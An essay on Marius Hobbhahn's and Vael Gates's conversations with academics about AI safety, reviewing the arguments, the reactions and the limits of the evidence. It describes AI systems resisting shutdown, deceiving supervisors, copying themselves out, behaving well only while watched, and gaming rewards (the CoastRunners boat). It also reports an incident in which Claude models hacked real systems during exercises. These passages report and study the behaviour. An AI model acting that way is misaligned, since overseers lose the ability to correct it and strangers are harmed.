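# What Marius Hobbhahn and others found when they discussed AI safety with academics

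## Who Hobbhahn talked to, and why

Marius Hobbhahn's *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, posted on the web forum LessWrong in October 2022, describes several years of conversations about the dangers of advanced AI that he had with people at universities while he was a machine learning student. He estimated that he spoke to between 100 and 200 people, mostly whoever was around. They were more open to the subject than he had expected. Most accepted that there was a problem and asked him to explain it further or tell them how they could help, but few changed what they worked on. Others have held such conversations more systematically, including Vael Gates, who recorded 97 interviews.

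Hobbhahn was then a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen in Germany, working on Bayesian machine learning (methods that let a model track how uncertain its predictions are). His CV also lists a part-time fellowship at Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. In May 2023 he co-founded Apollo Research, which names him as its chief executive. Apollo tests AI models for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), he describes testifying on the subject to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026.

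### The conversations

In the Tübingen AI Center's *Meet our Alumnus*, Hobbhahn remembers Tübingen for its talks and seminars and for easy access to professors, postdocs and students. He spoke mostly with PhD students, but also with bachelor's and master's students, some postdocs and a handful of professors. He gave an introductory talk in his own lab and another for ELLIS, a European network of machine learning researchers. He also co-founded a reading group in Tübingen, but closed it because steering people into online reading groups was more efficient. After a while he became known as "the AI safety guy", and some people wrote to him or struck up a conversation out of curiosity.

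Hobbhahn's biggest crowds were at two gatherings of doctoral students, where he stood beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction - questions welcome". The poster took about an hour to make and was meant mainly to get people talking. He showed it with Nikos Bosse at the ELLIS doctoral symposium, which had roughly 150 participants, and then at a boot camp with roughly 200. Hobbhahn's own graduate school, IMPRS-IS, runs the boot camp for doctoral researchers in Stuttgart and Tübingen.

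The figure for the symposium matches the 150 PhD students from 18 countries that ELLIS (2022) reports for its meeting in Alicante, Spain, three weeks before the post. ELLIS Alicante's *ELLIS Doctoral Symposium 2022* invited participants to bring a poster or software demonstration on any topic. AI safety was therefore one topic among many, and the students who stopped to discuss it had chosen to do so. This selection effect probably made Hobbhahn's audience seem keener to discuss AI safety than the average student there. ELLIS Alicante also lists him on the student team that organised the event.

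Hobbhahn's total is vague because he counted short chats, long discussions, group meetings and invited talks as "conversations". The two poster events had about 350 participants between them, more than his whole total, so he cannot have counted everyone who attended. He did not say how much contact he counted as a conversation, and he published no notes, transcripts or tallies of individual conversations. He told a reader who asked that nobody paid for the work. His account gives one participant's impressions. When another reader asked which senior academics had taken him seriously, he guessed at an answer and warned that his sample was too small for general conclusions.

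### What he meant by AI safety

Hobbhahn used "AI safety" narrowly, to mean research on preventing harm from very capable future AI systems. Its central problem is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Many academics understood the term more broadly and assumed he wanted to discuss fairness, self-driving cars or medical AI. They had reason to, since the theme at Alicante was "AI for Good" and four of the invited speakers held a panel on algorithmic fairness.

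Some of the literature covers both senses. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), which Hobbhahn liked to send to people afterwards, sets out four problems for machine learning researchers: building systems that withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems towards the right goals, and reducing the dangers of deployment. The third is alignment, and an engineer who has never thought about superhuman machines could work on the other three.

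To illustrate harm that nobody intended, Hobbhahn usually described a boat race from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a racing game, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward was the game's score, which players raise by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players. The software worked as designed, but the score it was trained to maximise was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted.

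Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Hobbhahn's example is a country that uses AI to build a surveillance state. In that case, the system does what its operators want, and the operators are the problem.

A boat going in circles hurts nobody. The argument that such a failure could lead to catastrophe rests on what Hobbhahn called instrumental incentives. If a system chooses actions by how well they serve a goal, and people switch it off or rewrite the goal, the original goal will go unmet. Avoiding both is therefore useful for almost any goal, even if the system doesn't fear death or hate people. In *Marius’ alignment pitch*, a write-up of what he usually told academics, Hobbhahn described this as an incentive to keep one's present goals and remove human control. He added that the neural networks of the day were too weak to understand this incentive or act on it. By 2024,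 Apollo Research had published evidence that leading models can scheme. The argument requires a system that plans towards a goal and can take into account that people could stop it. The boat agent could not take this into account, so the example shows how a goal can go wrong but not why a system would resist human control.

If a system of that kind were capable enough to get its way, the result might be human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Such a danger is usually called an existential risk, or x-risk. Hobbhahn told people that experts disagree widely about how large the risk from AI is. He did not think this disagreement had to be settled first, because he thought a 10% chance of things going really badly was enough to justify working on the problem full-time.

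How urgent AI safety seems to someone depends on their timelines, meaning when, if ever, they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most or all human intellectual work. One reader suggested that Hobbhahn tell academics who worried about their careers to stop making 20-year plans, because 2040 was "unlikely to be a real year". Hobbhahn replied that most people would think you were crazy for saying this, and that even most people in the alignment community were more confident than the reader that 2040 would come.

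### The situation in 2022

When Hobbhahn published his post, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, the standard example of an impressive AI system was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in 2020. In his simplest pitch, he asked people to consider how good GPT-3 was and how fast such models were improving, and then to imagine a similar system ten years on that nobody understood or could control. Shortly before ChatGPT's release, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson began a talk to a student group in Texas by asking who had tried GPT-3. He recounts in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that about half the hands went up, though the audience had come to hear about AI.

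Even people who followed the field closely could misjudge what the models were doing. Hobbhahn had claimed that language models were already connected to the internet and allowed to take actions on millions of machines. When a reader asked for a source, he pointed to WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could look things up online, and to a start-up called Adept, then conceded that he had probably overstated the claim.

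AI safety in the narrow sense had little standing in universities, and had developed largely outside them. It grew up around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which the self-taught writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded about 25 years ago. A few established academics had taken it up, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the AI professor David Krueger says that most of their colleagues dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their wariness to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. She also says that safety is now a very hot topic in computer science departments, so the reception Hobbhahn describes is specific to the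 time of his conversations.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was written for academics and did not discuss existential risk in full. In a later post, Hendrycks and a co-author explained that much of that audience would not have been receptive. By the summer of 2022, researchers were becoming less cautious about raising the subject. The organisers of the *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* believed theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for researchers who could explain how their work related to that risk.

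### Papers, citations and the cost of changing topic

Academic careers depend on publications. A student needs papers to get a PhD and more papers to get a good postdoctoral job, preferably well-cited ones in prestigious venues. In machine learning the most important venues are conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and luck plays a large part in which papers they accept. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS had two separate committees review the same tenth of the submissions, and each committee rejected 57% of the papers that the other accepted. A student who needs several acceptances in a few years can't easily risk working on a subject that reviewers may not take seriously.

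Hobbhahn made these incentives part of his pitch. He argued that academics can publish without having thought about safety, and that thinking about it takes time away from their next paper. Work aimed directly at safety is harder to publish, and people committed to one research agenda find it hard to switch to another.

Good evidence supports that last point. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues measured how far researchers moved from their existing work, across millions of papers and patents, and found that the impact of new research fell steeply with the distance. The pattern held almost everywhere in science. According to Nature Asia (2025), the main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015, and researchers who made large moves also had more trouble getting published and were less likely to write a paper that ranked among the most-cited 5%.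 The penalty applied even to COVID-19 research, which generally had more impact than usual, but markedly less when the researchers had moved far from their earlier work.

Machine learning is a more complicated case. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) follows researchers in the field through the rise of deep learning, the approach behind today's AI systems. Those who kept to their earlier topics published more, but after 2013 they had less impact, and the gap grew gradually over the decade. This may be consistent with the pivot penalty if changing topics helps researchers when the whole field is moving but hurts them a lot when they move alone. Neither study tested this, and both report correlations. Either way, a PhD student in 2022 had a short-term reason to stay put, since staying brings papers and the next job application needs them. Someone who switched to safety that year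 may well have benefited since, but nobody at a poster session could have promised them that.

### Why academics seemed worth the trouble

Some people in the AI safety community regarded academics as a lost cause, too busy with whatever they could publish. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on a forum for effective altruism (the philanthropic movement that has funded much of the field), accepts part of this complaint, including the pressure to publish fast and to conform. It defends academia mainly by pointing to its size. Measured by papers, commercial AI research was only about a tenth the size of academic research, so academia would contribute a lot to safety even if only a small share of its work helped. Counting papers overstates the universities' role, however, because companies build the leading models.

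Hendrycks wanted academics involved for a different reason. He thought the open problems would take thousands of researchers, far more than the effective altruism community could supply, and he wanted over a third of the machine learning field to work on safety.

Hobbhahn also hoped to recruit people to AI safety, but he came to put more weight on academics' influence on other people's research. They teach the next generation, review papers, influence funding and set research agendas. A professor who doesn't work on AI safety can still decide whether a student's paper on it gets a fair reading, and each reviewer who finds the subject respectable makes it a little less risky for the student to enter the field. Hobbhahn knows of people who went into AI safety because of a conversation with him, though he does not say how many.

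## Hobbhahn's report: what interested academics and what put them off

Hobbhahn found that people were more likely to be interested when he opened with a technical problem. He recommended starting with uncontrollability (the possibility that people could not stop or correct a powerful system) or interpretability (the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs). Another opening was that machine learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data. A listener can take all of these seriously without having a view on AGI or extinction.

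Hobbhahn preferred "uncontrollability" to "alignment" because "alignment" raises the question of whose values the system should follow. The writer Karl von Wendt had proposed similar wording, with Germany and the EU in mind. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn says that he and von Wendt had talked and had made similar observations.

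The texts Hobbhahn sent people afterwards also mattered. PhD students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even unreviewed preprints, but not blog posts. Yet one of the three texts he found most useful, *AGI safety from first principles*, was a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, so the format can't have been decisive. Content probably mattered too. The 28 researchers who rated introductory texts for *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* preferred the more technical and less philosophical ones.

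At first, Hobbhahn tried to convince people that AI safety mattered and that they should consider working on it. Most conversations felt like failures, since people rarely change their lives after one talk. He was also less willing to engage with criticism, because he was treating his best guess as settled. Later he tried to explain why some people worry about AI and let listeners draw their own conclusions. He thought that someone pushing a belief comes across like a Jehovah's Witness or a seller of fake Gucci bags.

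Hobbhahn still thought that most academics would agree, after a half-decent explanation, that AI safety is a relevant problem. This is hard to test, because he can always blame disagreement on a poor explanation.

Offering people options close to their own research helped most. Hobbhahn suggested two topics to those in reinforcement learning: reward design (working out what to reward so that a system does what its designers want) and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a goal by observing behaviour. He suggested interpretability to those who worked on neural networks. Someone with a narrow topic in robotics was further from AI safety research, so he would mention several options and talk about whichever ones excited them.

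Hobbhahn also learned from the academics, who pointed him to technical papers he hadn't known, told him which methods worked in practice and noticed steps missing from his argument. He had underestimated how much related work universities had already done, and thought the AI safety community sometimes reinvented it.

### One conversation, reconstructed

*Marius' alignment pitch* presents Hobbhahn's arguments in the order they appear on the poster and describes how people usually reacted.

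Hobbhahn begins by showing a graph from Epoch and explaining that models have tended to improve as developers combined more data, more computing power and larger networks. The student probably accepts this, perhaps adding that some network designs scale badly. Hobbhahn says there is no reason to treat human intelligence as a limit, since programs already beat people at chess, Go and many Atari games. He also asks whether human intelligence is as general as it seems, given how badly people do mental arithmetic.

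In the second part of his pitch, on control, he usually says only that there are technical arguments that deep learning systems could become uncontrollable or deceptive, and offers to go through them. If the student is curious, he explains the systems' instrumental incentives to resist human control. This is the most complex part, and he put it second only because that suited the poster's layout.

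Interpretability is easier to discuss. People who work with neural networks know that these are largely black boxes, and they keep agreeing. At the time, researchers could at best trace how a small version of GPT-2 carried out simple behaviours. Hobbhahn then tells the story of the boat that went in circles, which the student will recognise as a case of a badly chosen reward.

The last two claims are about society. One is that powerful tools call for caution, as with guns, viruses and nuclear weapons, and that we require a licence even to drive a car. The other is that the incentives are bad, because whoever builds AGI first seems likely to gain a large advantage, and one careless company or country can create a problem for everyone.

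By now the student wants to know what anyone can do about it. Hobbhahn goes through the current approaches to alignment and says he doesn't think any of them would solve the whole problem, even if it fully succeeded. Then he turns to the student's own research and suggests reward design.

Most of this pitch is easy to accept, but the argument for unintended catastrophe depends mostly on the claim about control, which Hobbhahn tended to skim over. Guns and nuclear weapons are dangerous mainly because of what people do with them, so they are better examples of misuse than of unintended catastrophe. A student could agree with nearly all of the pitch without having thought about why an AI system might resist its designers.

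### What met resistance

Opening with existential risk made people less likely to take Hobbhahn seriously. Some suspected him of "Pascal's mugging", which means claiming such enormous stakes that even a tiny chance of being right seems to justify action. Others thought he was trying to signal something about himself. He understood their reaction, because he is similarly sceptical when people claim that nuclear power plants or overuse of fertiliser will wipe out humanity. He can't think of a detailed mechanism by which either would do so, and academics new to the subject had the same difficulty with AI.

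Most people also thought intentional harm was a much bigger problem than unintended harm. They could easily imagine a surveillance state, but they had a strong intuition that AI is just a tool and will do what we want. The arguments that a system might learn the wrong goal were new to them and sounded a bit far-fetched. After some discussion, they usually agreed that the arguments were less crazy than they had seemed.

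A reader asked Hobbhahn for the best arguments he had heard against the risk from AI. He listed four: AI will stay controllable because it's just a tool, people have fixed big problems before, AI won't become capable enough, and progress is slow enough to leave time for fixes. The last two were predictions, and AI progress since 2022 counts heavily against them. Hobbhahn admitted he was heavily biased, but thought most dismissive answers were based on "vibes".

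Reactions also seemed to depend on seniority. Bachelor's and master's students were often the most receptive, though some knew too little about machine learning to discuss the details. PhD students could follow most of the technical arguments and were mostly interested. Postdocs and professors were the most dismissive, with a lot of variation. Hobbhahn offered three possible explanations:

- Their status depends on their current field, so they have a strong motive to carry on with it.
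- They had more power and experience than he did.
- They had worked with machine learning for years, had watched hype cycles die, and expected AI to be much worse than promised.

Hobbhahn warned that the pattern was not strong evidence, since he had spoken to only a handful of professors and some of them seemed genuinely interested. Vael Gates's interviews are more informative about seniority.

One reader, whose father works with people close to machine learning, thought that experience of hype might explain most of the dismissiveness. This fits Hobbhahn's impression that senior academics took safety seriously if they expected AI to transform the world soon. People who have seen hype before can judge a current system correctly and still be wrong about its successor. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini recalls representing Google and arguing that OpenAI was being unreasonably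 cautious about GPT-2. GPT-2 did no damage, but Carlini now thinks he was right for the wrong reasons, because the model was too incompetent to do harm and the people who worried about future models had a point.

### Agreement without action

Even people who agreed that AI safety was a really big problem, and knew they could contribute, rarely changed what they did. The risk to their careers was a large part of the reason, and they often cared most about how to combine safety with an academic career. Pointing to established academics in the field, such as Jacob Steinhardt and Sam Bowman, helped a little. The risk has probably shrunk since then. *You should go to ML conferences*, a later LessWrong post, lists papers relevant to safety or alignment among the best-paper awards at ICML and puts their share at about a third.

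Some people described their existing research as AI safety instead of changing it. This makes sense for a PhD student, since relabeling the work takes little effort and doesn't interrupt publishing. Hobbhahn didn't think people were trying to fool anyone, and admitted that he had once done the same. When he noticed others doing it, he asked simple questions, such as what problem the research addressed and why that problem was relevant to AI safety. He thought this might lead them to consider other ways of contributing, but he expected most of them not to change their research substantially.

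Relabelling is sometimes hard to tell from a real contribution. Hobbhahn himself encouraged people to look for safety topics near their own work, and he found some existing academic research on robustness and interpretability useful for safety. His questions are a reasonable test, because someone whose work bears on safety should be able to say how.

Some people outside computer science were willing to work on AI safety, but the field treated technical knowledge of machine learning as a requirement for joining. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller commented that many of his colleagues study human values and get excited when they hear that AI should be aligned with those values. When they asked whether AI safety researchers would respect their expertise and want to collaborate, he had to answer "Probably not".

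### When to bring up extinction

Hobbhahn wrote that he found it easier not to talk about existential risk unless people asked. A LessWrong reader called harfe objected that this would preserve some of the misunderstandings Hobbhahn complained about, because listeners may go on thinking that AI safety is about fairness or self-driving cars. Harfe suggested that "AGI safety" might be a more honest name.

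Hobbhahn replied that the name mattered much less than the arguments, and that he was mostly advising people not to start with existential risk. Many of his conversations did reach that topic, but only after 30 minutes of back and forth. His reply is milder than his post, and it addresses harfe's point only for long conversations, because many of his short chats probably ended before extinction came up.

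Another reader, Nisan, pointed out that the poster mentioned "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than humans, and asked whether that was alarmist. Hobbhahn answered that wording makes a big difference. He thought it clearly more persuasive to say that there are plausible arguments for extinction, and that experts are highly uncertain, than to say that we're all going to die. When someone asked whether he had convinced anyone that existential risk was non-negligible, he said probably not in the first conversation, but several people had found the argument interesting and came to think it more plausible over time.

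David Krueger, the AI professor, was blunter. In *Diary of a Doomer* (2026), Krueger describes telling strangers at conferences, around 2016, that AI safety meant trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that this was cool, then describe their own work on, for example, computer vision. Krueger felt like a member of a cult whose beliefs people politely avoid discussing.

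Bluntness worked better among people who already knew each other, since a stranger at a conference can walk away from an argument. A year or two earlier, Krueger had been a master's student in Montreal under Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. According to *Diary of a Doomer*, Bengio sent the group's mailing list a broadcast in which he played down the danger, and Krueger replied in support of the "alarmists". The discussion drew 66 replies, 11 of them from Bengio. Bengio soon softened his view and is now a prominent advocate for reducing the risk, though Krueger credits large language models with the biggest change in the field.

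Miller had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members over six years, and he thought the right opening depended on the listener's politics. Academics on the left often seemed more responsive to arguments about algorithmic bias, unemployment and the concentration of power. Libertarians responded more to censorship, authoritarianism and military misuse. Conservatives were often quite responsive to arguments about extinction, and Miller thought this was because they see civilisation as fragile. He also liked to start with films such as *Terminator 2* and *Ex Machina*, whereas Hobbhahn warned that academics distrust claims that sound like science fiction. Miller mostly talks to behavioural and biological scientists, so each may be right about his own audience.

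The machine learning researcher Collin Burns agreed with most of Hobbhahn's advice but thought long timelines were perhaps the biggest obstacle. Someone who expects AGI in a hundred years can accept the argument and still see no reason to act on it now. Burns added that recent progress had impressed most academics and made them more open to considering AGI.

Some researchers object more to the assumptions behind the questions they are asked than to the order of topics. In 2023, the organisation AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take a survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. For some questions,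 respondents had to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher takes for granted. He argued that almost any answer to those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

Dietterich does take risks from AI seriously. In a conversation with the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014), he named AI-enabled crime as an important short-term risk. He complained that the survey focused on how much to worry, when he thought researchers should be analysing each risk carefully.

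Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey but later regretted doing so, partly because it asked about human extinction without specifying a mechanism. A speaker can address this complaint by describing the mechanism first, much as Hobbhahn advised. Dietterich's objection is harder to address because he wants a careful analysis, which an hour of conversation doesn't provide.

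Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it's important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. Half of the 2,778 respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 5% or more. But in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam writes that a later University College London survey of over 4,000 researchers suggested that they were not concerned about an existential threat. The two results may be compatible, since a person can put the chance at 5% when asked for a number and still rarely worry about it.

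### What recollections can show

Hobbhahn published no notes or tallies, so his findings rest on memory. He is unlikely to be wrong that some academics thought AI safety meant fairness, or that PhD students worried about their publications. But memory is unreliable for judging how often something happened, and even less reliable for judging why it happened.

Hobbhahn's main advice was to open with a technical problem. He chose his openings himself instead of randomising which listeners heard about extinction first, and his approach changed over the years. By the time of his later pitches, he was also a more practised speaker and AI was more impressive. The advice may well be right, but his experience can't show how much of the difference in reactions came from the opening.

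He had the same problem when he claimed in 2022 that his conversations had become much easier and far more fruitful than three years earlier. Academics may have become more open because AI was now good enough for them to picture the danger, safety researchers explained it more rigorously, and some respected academics took it seriously. But Hobbhahn also suggested that he might have got better at the pitch, that people might trust him more now that he was a PhD student, or that he might just have lowered his standards, in which case his listeners might not have changed at all.

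All of these explanations predict that Hobbhahn would feel better about his conversations in 2022 than in 2019. To tell them apart, someone would have needed to give the same pitch to similar people in both years and measure their reactions without relying on the speaker's impression.

In *My hobby*, Leo Gao, who blogs as nablatheta, describes stopping 38 people at NeurIPS in 2024 and asking them what AGI stands for. Only 63% knew. He asked 115 people a year later, so the two years can be compared without relying on how the conversations felt. He also noticed that people's enthusiasm varied a lot depending on who was with him, so Hobbhahn's results may have depended partly on who he was.

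Hobbhahn also did no systematic follow-up, whereas Gates asked interviewees about the effects months later. Without follow-up, it's hard to tell agreement from politeness. For example, the strangers who told Krueger that AI safety was cool showed no sign of worrying about it. Miller, Burns and other commenters recognised Hobbhahn's experience, but this adds little because people who read these forums tend to share his concerns, and some had been making similar arguments.

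About a year after the post, Hobbhahn added a comment reviewing it. He had talked to few academics since, but to more and more lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, and people seemed much more receptive. They found it intuitively scary that companies were building something smarter than humans without knowing how to control it. That message is closer to the alarming opening he had advised against, but the audience was different and ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so its reception doesn't show that his advice about academics was wrong. More people than he expected spread the message or took some meaningful action, but he guessed that they were probably still fewer than 1 in 10.

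## Interviews and calls with follow-up questions

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, put similar arguments to researchers, but worked from a list of questions, recorded the answers and wrote to them again months later. Gates held 97 interviews over Zoom in February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT came out. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Ninety-two of the interviewees had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came from outside recommendations and had thought an unusual amount about alignment.

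Many of Hobbhahn's listeners had chosen to walk up to a poster about AI safety. Gates avoided this selection effect by leaving AI safety out of the invitation. According to a LessWrong comment by Gates, the email asked for help with a study of how active AI researchers see the future of their field, and offered money. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% replied, which biased the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or get paid. The project's website, *Interviews*, describes the 92 interviewees as randomly selected, but only the invitations can have been random. At a 5% response rate, 92 interviews would take more than 1,800 emails, and the views of the people who didn't reply are unknown.

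Of the 97 interviewees, 87 were men, 57 worked in the United States, 38 were PhD students and only three were full professors. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

### The CEO AI

Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI, then whether anyone would ever build a system general enough to do every human job, such as a "CEO AI" or a scientist AI. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 interviewees said this would happen. Among them, the most common estimate was 50 to 200 years, and about a third expected it within 50 years. In a Stanford seminar that June, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI* (2022), Gates said the models released in April and May were already evidence for shorter timelines.

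Gates then used the CEO AI as the example for both main arguments. For the alignment argument, Gates imagined telling it to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Someone has to translate that instruction into mathematics that a machine can optimise, and researchers find this hard to do for human values. Gates asked what people thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

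In the argument from instrumental incentives, the CEO AI notices that some of its plans are failing because people shut it down, so it prevents them from doing that. Or, if it needs human approval and people want a one-page memo, it can leave some of the information out of the memo. Hobbhahn tended to skim over this argument, so Gates's interviews provide more evidence of how researchers react to it.

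Of the 95 people who gave some answer on the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point, and 55 of 91 said the same of the instrumental incentives argument. These totals include people who also disagreed at some point. 58 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both and at most 37 accepted it throughout. At most 40 of the 91 accepted the instrumental incentives argument throughout.

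Gates often argued back, so some people may have been persuaded and others may have been thinking aloud or being polite. Each question also asked both whether something would happen and whether it was dangerous. When Gates put the question about instrumental incentives to the seminar audience, one person agreed about the incentive but was unsure about the danger, an answer that fits neither "valid" nor "invalid" well.

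### Objections and replies

Many of the interviewees who disagreed thought that developers would test systems and fix any faults before release. Gates replied that trial and error works only if people can switch off a failed system and try again, so a system with a reason to prevent this might leave them only one attempt. *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls a related difficulty the King Lear problem. Lear had to decide how much power to give his daughters by watching how they behaved while he still had it. Likewise, an AI may behave well while people are in charge and differently once they aren't, and nobody can run a clean test of this in advance. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* adds that people can correct faults they recognise, but can't reliably check work too complex for them to understand.

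Others expected people or other AI systems to supervise a powerful AI, or thought someone could always turn it off. Gates answered that a system could deceive its supervisor if it reasoned better than the supervisor did, and that it might copy itself onto the internet before anyone turned it off. Both replies assume a very capable system. The objections are mostly right for weaker systems, and the disagreement is about whether supervision can keep up as systems improve.

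Another common objection was that nobody would design the objective so badly. The boat that went in circles, which Gates also used as an example, is a good reply because its designers thought the score was sensible. A system can also have instrumental incentives that nobody designed. Some interviewees made a better version of the objection, arguing that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. A CEO AI that is slightly wrong about side effects isn't obviously a catastrophe, and it's unclear from the example how wrong it would have to be to cause one.

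Some pointed out that humans are misaligned too, in that people have always had conflicting goals, yet society has survived. Gates gave three reasons to expect AI to be different: most people have much less power than a very advanced AI would, people resemble each other more than they would resemble an AI, and we get to choose how we build it. David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher in Toronto, let Gates publish his interview under his name. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he draws an analogy with primates, saying that they produced something very slightly smarter than themselves and very slightly unaligned, and now it doesn't matter what any monkey does. Society may survive human conflicts partly because no person is that much smarter than the others.

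Seventeen people said misuse was a bigger problem, which Hobbhahn's listeners had often said too. Gates didn't ask everyone about this, so more may have agreed. Eleven said other large-scale risks were more dangerous than AGI. Gates thought Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interviews, had influenced them.

Misuse is real. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that people had tried to use Claude models for activities including cyber operations, influence operations and surveillance. Someone who thinks misuse is worse has a good reason to work on it, but still needs another reason to reject the argument about unintended harm. Duvenaud, for example, worried both about machines making themselves more powerful and about governments using AI to control people, and he wondered why AI safety researchers didn't talk more about the second.

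Gates and Lukas Trötzmüller later turned the objections into an interactive website. Readers say whether they agree with an argument, and if they don't, they choose an objection and read a counterargument. People can explain what they actually think in a conversation, but the website gives them a limited choice of objections, followed by a lot of text arguing against the one they choose. In *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023), the two worry that this may make some readers more resistant.

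### Examples from current systems

Some of the interviewees who didn't want to work on alignment said they would need to see examples of these problems in current systems. Gates couldn't give them a real case of instrumental incentives, and told the seminar audience that 2022 systems weren't good enough at reasoning to have such incentives.

Better examples now exist. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to get into a security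 company's database. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

This is a good example for the alignment argument, since Anthropic wanted a model that solves the exercise without attacking strangers. It is weaker evidence for instrumental incentives, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The closest example was tiny in scale. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. Apollo Research's evidence of scheming is more relevant to whether a model would resist its developers.

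The incidents are also relevant to the objection about testing. Anthropic had seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models, but its pre-release checks did not reveal how severe the problem was. It had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Anthropic improved its testing by adding such an exercise, but only after the harm had occurred.

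### What people reported months later

On 29 July 2022, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the 97 people, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) that it had caused them to take a new action at work. The missing answers from the other 15 interviewees can't change the first result much. The share would be 43% if none of them had experienced a lasting effect and 59% if all of them had.

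The answers are harder to interpret, because Gates asked for a yes or no without asking which way beliefs had moved. Someone who came away more convinced that the worry was silly could honestly answer yes. Of the people who had called the alignment argument valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of everyone else who replied. Some of the sceptics may have accepted the argument later, while others may have just found the discussion interesting or become surer of their objections.

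Gates also asked some interviewees whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen showed some interest, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or need a more specific research question or incentives to work on one. Eleven of the 13 later answered the part of the follow-up about new actions, and none reported any, while about a quarter of those who had said no to working on alignment did. At that rate, about three of the 11 would have reported an action, so the difference may well be chance. Still, it is a reason not to treat interest during a conversation as a sign that someone will act.

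A "new action" could also be almost anything, and Gates suggested it might mean involving a colleague. If some of the actions were small, the 15% is consistent with Hobbhahn's guess of fewer than 1 in 10.

There was no comparison group of researchers who spent an hour talking about something else. Interviewees judged for themselves how the interview had affected them, in reply to an email from the person who had interviewed and paid them. New AI models had also come out between the interviews and the email. Someone who became more worried after seeing them might attribute some of that worry to the interview, particularly if the interview was the first time they had thought about the subject.

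The figures from the interviews themselves have other problems. Gates tended not to ask people about working on alignment if they thought AGI would never happen or had rejected the arguments, because the question would have frustrated them. Only 55 people gave an answer, and the 13 who showed interest are probably a larger share than if everyone had been asked. The same goes for the 24 of 58 who said they had changed their minds about something during the interview.

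Deciding whether a rambling answer counted as "valid" also took judgment. One person, who wasn't the interviewer, did most of this tagging, with some help and corrections from Gates. The taggers could see the rest of a person's answers, and nobody checked all of the tags a second time, so a difference of a few people between two groups may come from the tagging.

### Who agreed

Gates's data don't support Hobbhahn's impression that senior academics were the most dismissive. Age made little difference to whether people accepted the arguments, and those who rejected them were, if anything, slightly younger. People who accepted both arguments had a higher average h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written.

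This is only weak evidence against Hobbhahn, because Gates's sample had an average age of 31 and contained few senior academics. Gates's own impression was closer to Hobbhahn's. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) suggests that older, established people have more settled views and need much more dialogue before they change their minds. Both could be true, since a professor can accept an argument and still be very reluctant to act on it.

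People at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments. Among 67 people, the correlation between accepting them and the university's rank was -0.37, on a scale from -1 to 1. It is negative because the best university has rank 1. But Gates's team calculated hundreds of correlations without correcting for how many they ran, so chance alone could easily have produced one this strong.

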